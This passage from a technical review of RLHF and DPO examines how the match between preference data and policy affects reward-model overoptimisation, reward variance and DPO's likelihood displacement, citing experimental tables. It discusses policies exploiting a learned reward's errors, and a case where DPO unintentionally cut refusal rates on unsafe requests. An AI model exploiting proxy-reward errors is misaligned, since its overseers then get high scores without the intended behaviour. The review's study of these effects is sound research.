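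They ran SFT on GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) with half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the other half, about 75,000 pairs, as preference data. For each prompt, they generated an answer from the current policy and used an embedding model (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers) to measure how close the answer's style was to that of each response in the pair. They selected 2,000 pairs by one of four rules, trained a reward model on them and ran PPO. Then they repeated the selection with the updated policy and trained for a second round. Between 51% and 71% of the selected prompts were the same in both rounds.

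Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which answer was more helpful on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often it preferred the model trained on selected pairs, first over a PPO model whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs, then over one whose reward model was trained on all 75,000.

| Pairs selected for similarity of | Against 2,000 random pairs: round 1, round 2 | Against 75,000 pairs: round 1, round 2 |
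|---|---|---|
| both responses | 54%, 55% | 38%, 41% |
| the chosen response in half the pairs, the rejected in the other half | 50%, 53% | 36%, 55% |
| the rejected response | 53%, 57% | 37%, 55% |
| the chosen response | 56%, 59% | 40%, 41% |

The four selection rules gave win rates between 50% and 56% in the first round, when the reward model was trained on the same number of pairs as the baseline (2,000). The standard error of a win rate from 1,000 comparisons is about 1.6 points, so three of the rules had a small advantage and the fourth had none. Win rates were higher in the second round, but the reward model had by then trained on another 2,000 pairs, so the baseline with 2,000 random pairs is a weaker comparison.

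Krishna and Sahoo highlight two rates of 55% against the full dataset, which suggest that a few thousand well-chosen pairs can be as effective as 75,000. Oddly, selecting for similarity to the chosen response gave the best results against 2,000 random pairs but lost to the full dataset, while the even split did worst against the random pairs but beat the full dataset. Two of the selection rules improved by 18 or 19 points between rounds, and the other two hardly changed. Krishna and Sahoo list the small model, the use of only two rounds and the lack of human judgements as limitations, and the large improvement should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

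In the first round, which is more consistent, all four selected sets clearly lost to the full dataset. However, the full-data baseline had 37 times as many pairs, and its PPO run took 56 hours, compared with an hour and a half for the selected sets. Its lead could therefore come from the longer policy training as easily as from a more accurate reward model.

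## How the match affects optimisation against a learned reward

If a reward model overrates a rare response, training the policy against it can make that response common. How common it becomes depends on the KL penalty, how long training runs and how much the reward model's scores differ between the policy's responses.

### One PPO step

In a PPO step, the policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each response. The training code then subtracts each response's KL penalty, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, from its score.

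Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write some response. The penalty is 0.05 times the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.07, so a score of 0.80 counts as 0.73. If the policy is instead a quarter as likely as the reference model to write the response, the score rises by 0.07.

PPO compares this adjusted reward with the reward its value function predicted. If the reward is higher than predicted, the update makes the response's tokens more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. PPO also clips each update to limit how much one batch can change the probabilities, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model over the whole run.

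When the data match, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the responses that the reward model trained on, but when they don't, it can keep the policy away from those responses. In the earlier three-answer example, the SFT model gives A or B 95% of the time, but 85% of the responses in the mismatched data are C. A policy that writes C 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 2.39 from the SFT model. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is 1.19, which is more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. The policy will therefore still write mostly A and B, which made up only 15% of the reward model's training data, and training will make little use of the reward model's accuracy on C.

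A penalty this strong also limits the damage, since a policy that hardly changes can't exploit many of the learned reward's errors. The match matters more at the weaker penalties people use in practice, where the policy can change enough to improve or get worse.

### How overoptimisation develops

Overoptimisation often causes the true reward to fall after an initial rise, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

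Finding that turning point with human judges would be expensive, because they would have to rate new samples throughout the run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model instead, as Ackermann and colleagues later did. The smaller reward model that learns from its labels is the "proxy". Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, restate the law for the gold score under reinforcement learning as

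$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it trained on. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain is gone entirely at $e$ times that distance, which is 7.4 times the KL divergence because $d$ is a square root. A run that peaks at a divergence of 50 would thus be back to its starting quality at about 370.

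Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score there, which fits poorly with the usual account of the penalty. In their experiments, the penalty could stop the policy before it diverged too far, but stopping training early would have worked about as well. The penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors along the way. Using a larger policy didn't help either, since large and small policies reached their best gold scores at similar divergences.

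More preference data helps. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a newer scaling law that explicitly includes the amount of data. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variance in their results.

The 2022 formula has no term for the source of the compared responses. Evidence that more labels delay overoptimisation does not establish that matching their source does too. Testing the effect of matching requires changing the source while holding the number of labels fixed.

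### Collecting preferences on newer policies

Iterated RLHF comes close to such a test. In each round, the latest policy generates new response pairs, people or a gold model label them, a new reward model is trained on them, and the policy is trained again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the practice to Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic's developers attributed their reward model's poor robustness and calibration to a lack of data on high-scoring responses, and they collected new comparisons to fill the gap.

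Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a small scale. The policy was Pythia 410M after SFT on AlpacaFarm, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by 0.02.

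In the first round, the SFT model wrote both responses in every pair, so the responses were matched by construction. The policy still overoptimised, and its gold score collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200. Matched data therefore don't prevent overoptimisation when the penalty is this weak.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, using the maximum mean discrepancy, because averages can hide disagreement among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the discrepancy rose again after the policy had come close to the distribution of the reward model's training responses and moved on to higher divergences, and it rose fastest in the first round. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism behind the matching argument, since the two rewards disagreed more as the policy moved away from the training data.

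The later rounds varied which pairs the reward model trained on, with the policy restarting from the SFT model each time:

| Training pairs in the fourth round | Amount of data compared with round one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| newest policy's pairs only | the same | no collapse at high divergence |
| a sample from all rounds | the same | slightly better than the newest pairs alone |
| all pairs from all rounds | four times as much | best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |

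The first row is the most informative about the effect of match. The reward models in rounds one and four had the same starting point and amount of data, but the first was trained on pairs from the SFT model and the second on pairs from a later policy. The second withstood much more optimisation. So if training will move the policy far from the SFT model, comparisons that match the later policy are better than comparisons that match the SFT model. This result comes from four random seeds, while most of the other configurations had eight.

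The last row is harder to interpret because using every pair covers the whole path from the SFT model to the latest policy but also quadruples the data. Sampling from all rounds gives similar coverage without the extra data, and it was only a little better than using the newest pairs. Most of the advantage of using every pair therefore probably comes from the number of labels.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, training couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and the mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. New comparisons can correct the reward model, but a policy that has already collapsed onto a narrow set of responses gives the corrected model little variety to reward. Starting each round partway between the previous policy and the point where that policy began did better, but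 it also failed to recover the worst runs.

Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The models were tiny and the labels were simulated, so the number of useful rounds may well differ for a large model with human annotators.

### Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

Overoptimisation happens when the policy makes fast progress towards the wrong reward. A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Accuracy doesn't measure this second failure, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the reward model scores two responses.

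Suppose a policy gives one response a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Language models turn scores called logits into probabilities, and here the difference between two logits settles the choice. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that difference is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times (r_1 - r_2) = 0.21\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

If one reward model scores the responses 0.02 apart, the gradient is 0.0042. If another has the same accuracy and ranks them in the same order but scores them 0.6 apart, the gradient is 0.126, 30 times as large.

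The reward gap between two responses affects both how fast training proceeds and where it ends. If the reward model scores the less likely response higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the known solution to the KL-penalised objective raises that response's probability from 0.30 to only 0.34 when the gap is 0.02, but to 0.99 when the gap is 0.6.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, develop this into a general result about reward variance, meaning the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. In the example it is 0.000084 for the small gap and 0.0756 for the large one. They prove that the time needed for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

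$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

with the other features of the problem held fixed. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result holds for the true reward as well as the learned one, and it holds however accurate the reward model is.

In a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable logit, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast by scoring one good response far above all the others. They also show that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. A reward model that separates only responses the policy never generates gives that policy almost no gradient, but it may work very well for another policy.

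Multiplying all the rewards by 30 may not solve the problem, because it has the same effect on the objective as dividing the KL coefficient by 30 and also multiplies the noise in the gradient estimates. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards didn't change their results.

### Whether matched data increase the variance

A reward model trained on GPT-4 answers paired with Flan-T5 answers can predict most labels from length or polish. Two samples from the same SFT model may be equally long and polished, so that reward model would give them nearly the same score. Training on pairs of the SFT model's own responses plausibly helps, because the reward model must then learn other differences to predict the labels.

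Razin and colleagues tested the effect, though their main aim was to obtain reward models that varied in accuracy and variance. They started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and replaced the responses for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the prompts with pairs that the SFT model had written. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs, so the prompts and labeller stayed the same. The table gives the reward variance for each share.

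| Starting model and SFT data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, AlpacaFarm | 0.314 | 0.438 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.630 |
| Pythia 1B, AlpacaFarm | 0.374 | 0.605 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.660 |
| Pythia 1B, AlpacaFarm, different gold model | 0.405 | 0.453 | 0.596 | 0.676 | 0.682 |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of variation in the scores that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts, and the policy can't learn from it because its outputs don't affect which prompts it gets. In the first row, the policy could learn from only 31% of the variation when no pairs were matched, compared with 63% when all were.

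Matched pairs therefore increase reward variance, at least for small models with simulated labels and SFT data unlike the preference data. They made no consistent difference in the last row, where the SFT stage used the preferred responses from the preference set itself and the variance was already 0.746 without any on-policy pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the greater similarity between the SFT model's outputs and the dataset's responses. Choosing the instruction-tuning data to suit the preference data thus had much the same effect on variance as generating new preference pairs.

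Running SFT on the preferred responses widened the spread of the scores but did little to put them in the right order. When none of the pairs were on-policy, the Pythia 1B reward model correctly ranked 55.3% of the policy's own pairs after SFT on AlpacaFarm and 56.7% after SFT on UltraFeedback, barely better than guessing. With only on-policy pairs, the figures were 66.2% and 70.2%.

A standard accuracy test would have been misleading. For Pythia 2.8B, accuracy on UltraFeedback's own responses fell from 76.2% to 63.0% as the share of on-policy pairs rose from 0% to 100%. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset's responses but poor on the policy's tended to be less effective for training the policy and to cause overoptimisation.

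More variance isn't always better. The gold model had a variance of only 0.256 in the first setting, so the proxies were exaggerating differences as well as detecting them. Training on these exaggerated scores beat training directly on the gold reward for the first couple of epochs, but the true reward then levelled off sooner and could decline.

After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward for Pythia 2.8B, but only 0.41, 0.39 and 0.26 in the other three settings. Each figure comes from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in all four settings (0.94, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.29). These runs used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute and compares each response with other samples for the same prompt. The bound covers policy gradient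 methods in general, but the correlations may not carry over to large PPO runs.

A second set of experiments trained several policies with each of four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest variance for every policy and the largest gains in its own score. But it raised Pythia 1B's true reward by only 0.108, while a more accurate reward model with lower variance raised it by 0.176. The best reward model was also different for each of three 1-billion-parameter starting policies, although one of those results was nearly a tie.

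### When the reward model and the policy start from different models

The match depends on the reward model's starting model as well as its preference data. In the PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2*, reward models often failed to improve the Tulu 3 8B SFT model when they were built from a different starting model. Some of those runs used the same preference data as the successful ones, so the effect of the starting model can be separated from that of the data.

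All 17 runs used prompts from the Tulu preference set and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Each run's score is its average over nine tasks at its best checkpoint. The table also gives results for best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. The two methods used different sets of tasks, so their scores are comparable only within a column. The table omits three deliberately poor reward models.

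| Reward models | Runs | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu starting model, Tulu pairs with or without Skywork pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu starting model, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starting model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The first row shows that benchmark accuracy matters little once a reward model is reasonably good. A range of 19 points in accuracy produced a range of barely one point after PPO. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

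The cleanest comparison of starting models is between reward models trained on the same combination of Tulu and Skywork pairs, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. PPO raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 60.4 with the reward model that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, but only to 54.5 and 55.8 with the two that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

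Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so this is not a difference between base models. The two models differ in what their developers did after pretraining.

The Llama-based reward models did best with best-of-16, so they were good at picking out the Tulu model's better responses. Best-of-16 needs only a good ranking, and it stays very close to the SFT model, at a KL divergence of at most about 1.8. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, and it can move the policy to responses that the SFT model rarely writes. The failure under PPO could therefore come from low reward variance or from errors that appear only after the policy has moved, and the published scores fit either explanation.

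*RewardBench 2* collected eight models' responses to 977 prompts and checked how various reward models ranked them. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own model family higher than other reward models did, even after allowing for their training data. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama-like responses at the expense of task performance, although the experiment didn't test this.

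In the second row of the table, reward models trained only on Skywork pairs gave worse PPO results than those trained on Tulu pairs, but adding Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs did no visible harm. These results are consistent with a reward model needing enough relevant comparisons and not being harmed by the addition of others.

These results cover one policy and three reward models from a different lineage, which is weak evidence for a general rule. *RewardBench 2* recommends that developers copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model directly. Still, this remedy takes little extra work, since it requires another training run but no new preference labels.

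## How the match affects direct preference optimisation

A mismatch in the preference data affects DPO's policy directly, but it affects PPO's policy only through the reward model's scores. If the dataset's responses are unlike anything the policy writes, much of DPO's training may adjust probabilities that hardly affect the policy's output.

### What one update changes

Differentiating the DPO loss for a single pair gives

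$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. The margin, $m = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$, is the amount by which the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference model does. Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows.

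The formula includes only the two responses in the pair. It doesn't weight the pair by how likely the policy is to write either response, so every pair starts with the same weight, $\beta/2$. In the earlier policy-gradient example, by contrast, the reward gap was multiplied by both responses' probabilities (0.7 × 0.3), so a response that the policy almost never writes would have almost no influence.

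The simplest case is a policy with a separate logit for each of three responses to one prompt. The bracketed term is then 1 for the chosen response's logit, −1 for the rejected response's logit and 0 for the third. The table shows an update that adds 1 to the chosen logit and subtracts 1 from the rejected one. The numbers are invented.

| | Third response | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair, before | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
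| Mismatched pair, after | 0.915 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| Matched pair, before | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matched pair, after | 0.062 | 0.846 | 0.092 |

The margin rises by 2 in both cases, so the DPO loss falls by the same amount. With the matched pair, the policy goes from giving the better response half the time to giving it 85% of the time. With the mismatched pair, it still gives its usual response nine times in ten, slightly more often than before, even though nobody compared that response with any other. A developer can therefore learn little from a falling DPO loss about how much the model's behaviour has changed.

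Real language models use shared parameters for all responses rather than a separate logit for each, so training a model on responses it didn't write can also change the ones it does write. The Tulu model's gains from pairs written by two small Qwen models must have come from an effect like this. Sharing parameters also lets updates change other responses in unwanted ways.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

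*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. However, PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. Every policy has an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its DPO loss is the reward-model loss of that implicit reward. If PPO optimises a learned reward exactly, the resulting policy's implicit reward equals the learned reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The policy therefore fits the preference pairs as well as the reward model does. So if PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy.

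The second half rests on a counterexample with three responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is smallest whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy with probabilities 1, 0 and 0 meets this condition, but so does one with 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which 90% of the time gives a response that no one has judged. PPO can't produce the second policy, because the KL penalty for a response that the reference model never gives is infinite.

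The theorem covers every policy that minimises the loss exactly, whereas training follows one path from the reference model. If each response has its own logit, that path never leads to the bad policy, because a DPO update does not change the third response's logit and always makes the chosen response more likely.

The counterexample also depends on the reference model giving the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability is 0.01 instead, and each of the other responses has 0.495, the bad policy is a PPO solution as well. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is the best policy for a reward model that scores the third response 0.61 above the first and ranks the second far below both. That reward model fits the one comparison perfectly. So when the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model is flexible enough, DPO and PPO have the same set of possible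 solutions but differ in which one training finds.

PPO has an advantage in that search because it samples from the policy. If the policy starts writing the third response, the response appears in PPO's samples and the KL penalty applies to it, while DPO never trains on it. The paper illustrates this with a toy problem of eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although the preference data did not cover it. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

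### The Safe-RLHF experiment

The Safe-RLHF safety rates given earlier come from the same 2024 paper, which trained Llama 2 7B. Each pair in Safe-RLHF has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer. The experimenters treated the more helpful response as the preferred one when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They further fine-tuned the Alpaca model on the safe responses in Safe-RLHF to bring it closer to the preference data, and used the result as both the starting model and the reference model.

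The table gives the share of safe responses, followed by helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model that the dataset's developers released.

| Starting model | Before preference training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6%, −2.62 | 55.4%, −4.19 | 99.5%, 1.69 |
| Further SFT on safe responses | 52.1%, −2.12 (probably this model) | 71.8%, −1.62 | 99.6%, 4.47 |

The experimenters attribute the 16.4-point improvement in DPO's safety rate to a smaller distribution shift. But SFT on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so the second model should start out safer even if the match makes no difference.

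The model with further SFT probably had a safety rate of 52.1% itself, although the paper doesn't explicitly give the figure. A separate table lists a Llama 2 model, labelled only "SFT", at 52.1%. This can't be the Alpaca model, which scored 41.6%. The DPO results listed with it match runs that started from the model with further SFT, although the PPO result matches the run that started from the Alpaca model.

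If it does, the extra SFT accounts for 10.5 of the 16.4 points before DPO begins. DPO then added 19.7 points, compared with 13.8 when it started from the Alpaca model, so a better match could explain about 6 points. Even those might have another cause, since the extra SFT changed more about the model than its match with the preference data.

The helpfulness scores support the matching argument better. DPO made the Alpaca model less helpful by 1.57 points but the other model more helpful by 0.50. The other model scored 2.57 points higher after DPO, and only 0.50 of that gap existed beforehand. But starting from the other model instead of the Alpaca model raised helpfulness after PPO by even more, 2.78 points. The paper's conclusion that distribution shift affects DPO more than PPO therefore fits the safety rates but not the helpfulness scores.

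The choice of training pairs affected DPO's results at least as much as the starting model did. Dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and helpfulness from −1.62 to 2.46. In such a pair, DPO makes an unsafe response more likely because the other is worse. Also dropping the pairs in which both responses were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86.

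A second comparison used APPS, a set of programming problems. DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained Code Llama 13B and 12.8% when it started from an SFT version closer to the preference data. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% respectively. The SFT model could already solve an estimated 12.7% of problems before DPO. This estimate averages its published scores on easy, medium and hard problems with weights of 1, 3 and 1, which reproduce the reported PPO average. DPO therefore made almost no difference to the SFT model but greatly damaged the pretrained one.

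The worst result came from CodeContest, a harder programming dataset, where DPO trained on the correct and incorrect solutions supplied with the dataset. The SFT version of Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Mismatch can't fully explain this, since a version of DPO that trained on the model's own solutions reached only 3.2%.

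### When the chosen response becomes less likely

If each response had its own logit, a DPO update would always raise the chosen response's probability. In language models that probability often falls even as the loss improves, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. If the chosen response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the gap has grown. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability must then go to responses outside the pair.

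Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training a model with one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers and then running DPO on one prompt at a time. The model had to answer in one word whether it agreed with a statement.

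Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

This happens because of how a language model computes its logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Each word also has a vector, and the word's logit is the dot product of the two. An update that favours "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the logit of every other word whose vector points in that direction.

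A made-up example in two dimensions shows the reversal. Let the first number measure how negative a word is and the second how emphatic:

| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

"No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1), so the hidden vector becomes less negative and less emphatic. The margin between the two words rises by 2, as in the separate-logit example. But "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" becomes six times as likely, because the easiest way to move away from "Never" is to become less negative. The example keeps the word vectors fixed, whereas real training changes them too.

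Razin and colleagues prove a more general version, treating both the hidden vectors and the word vectors as freely trainable. For longer responses, the chosen response tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two responses similarly. They condense this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden vectors along the chosen response and $H_l$ for the sum along the rejected one, it is

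$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means greater similarity. They derived this formula by setting many of the theorem's coefficients to 1, after finding that most are positive in practice. They then tested the score by running DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the losses.

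Two samples from the same model are often similar, which complicates the argument for matching. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per request from the model itself, so the responses matched the model as closely as possible. They preferred refusals to compliance, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals.

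DPO cut Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to teach the models to refuse. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell similarly. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability from refusals to compliance.

DPO on responses from a varied set of other models, with human labels, didn't cause this drop in refusal rate. Those pairs also had a clearer contrast, so the result doesn't show that other models' responses are better in general. The refusal rate rose when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of the model's own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure how similar the two responses in a pair are. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. These pairs still came from the model itself, so the problem was the similarity of the two responses, and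 a developer can filter out similar pairs without changing the source.

### When the rejected response is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a different problem, which they call the squeezing effect. It arises when training lowers the probability of an output that the model was already unlikely to produce, and it gets worse when the instruction-tuning data and preference data don't match.

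A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers one token's log-probability, with nothing else in the loss, raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta\pi_i$, so the most probable token gets the largest boost. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last, the new probabilities are 0.958, 0.023, 0.018 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the most probable token gained almost six, mostly from the other two tokens. If the step had pushed down the most probable token instead, its probability would have fallen to 0.887 and the other three would have risen.

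In the separate-logit example these boosts cancel, because the step towards the chosen response lowers every other logit by as much as the step against the rejected response raises it. They also cancel at the first token of a real pair. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens in different contexts, so the two steps no longer cancel exactly.

On-policy responses are sampled from the model, so it is reasonably likely to write them. Responses by people or other models often include tokens that the model would hardly ever choose, and training against those tokens causes a stronger squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images, finds the same effect with "easy negatives", rejected responses that training still pushes down too strongly when the loss is already small.

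Ren and Sutherland studied the effect in Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, training on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data or from UltraFeedback. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and various other texts all fell. The log-probabilities fell more slowly for rephrasings of the chosen responses than for rephrasings of the rejected ones, so the preference carried over to texts outside the dataset.

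The probability had moved to the most likely tokens. At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland took the log-probability of the most likely next token, then added these up. The average total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This sum is not the log-probability of any response the model would write, since each prediction follows the dataset's text and not the model's own. Its rise shows that the predictions had become much more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain why some models repeat themselves after DPO.

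*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern with smaller numbers. DPO on Pythia 410M lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the most likely alternative rose by 5.85. The margin between chosen and rejected responses grew, but the average change makes a chosen response about 150,000 times less likely.

These figures also suggest a limit to matching, because even a rejected response that the SFT model often writes will become unlikely if training keeps lowering its probability. DPO's updates shrink slowly as the margin grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 14.45 still leaves the update at 38% of its initial strength. *Gradient-Gated DPO* therefore weakens the update against a rejected response, but only once that response has become very unlikely, since many rejected responses still provide useful information before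 then.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon. Their symptoms overlap, but the two explanations have different implications for the data. Sampling both responses from the SFT model makes the rejected response more probable under that model, which reduces squeezing, but it can also make the two responses more alike, which increases displacement. Together, the two explanations favour pairs that the SFT model could plausibly have generated and that differ clearly in quality.

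### Adding rejected responses to the instruction-tuning data

Ren and Sutherland's remedy changes the instruction-tuning data to suit the preference data. Before DPO, they run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. DPO then has to undo the training on the rejected responses, but these are no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability.

They compared this with ordinary SFT on the chosen responses alone. Both versions had two epochs of SFT followed by identical DPO. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the version whose SFT included both kinds of response.

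| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new version was slightly worse than the other before DPO, as one would expect of a model trained on inferior answers, but better afterwards. Other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the explanation predicts. But the judges disagree about the size of the advantage, and the new version also trained on twice as many responses per epoch of SFT.

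Extending ordinary SFT doesn't have the same effect. Ren and Sutherland found that a longer SFT stage made the fall in probabilities during DPO worse. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), SFT on the chosen programs raised their probability steadily, but it fell again once DPO began. Ordinary SFT brings the model closer to the chosen response in each pair, but can leave the rejected response as unlikely under the model as before.

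The remedy has a drawback when the rejected responses are dangerous. On Safe-RLHF, it would mean training the model to give harmful answers and then relying on DPO to undo that training.

### When DPO and two-stage RLHF differ without any mismatch

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF and DPO can differ even when both responses in every pair come from the reference model, so mismatched data is not the only possible cause of DPO's weaker results.

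They first ask what each method can achieve with unlimited data and perfect optimisation when its models are too limited. "Two-stage RLHF" here means fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
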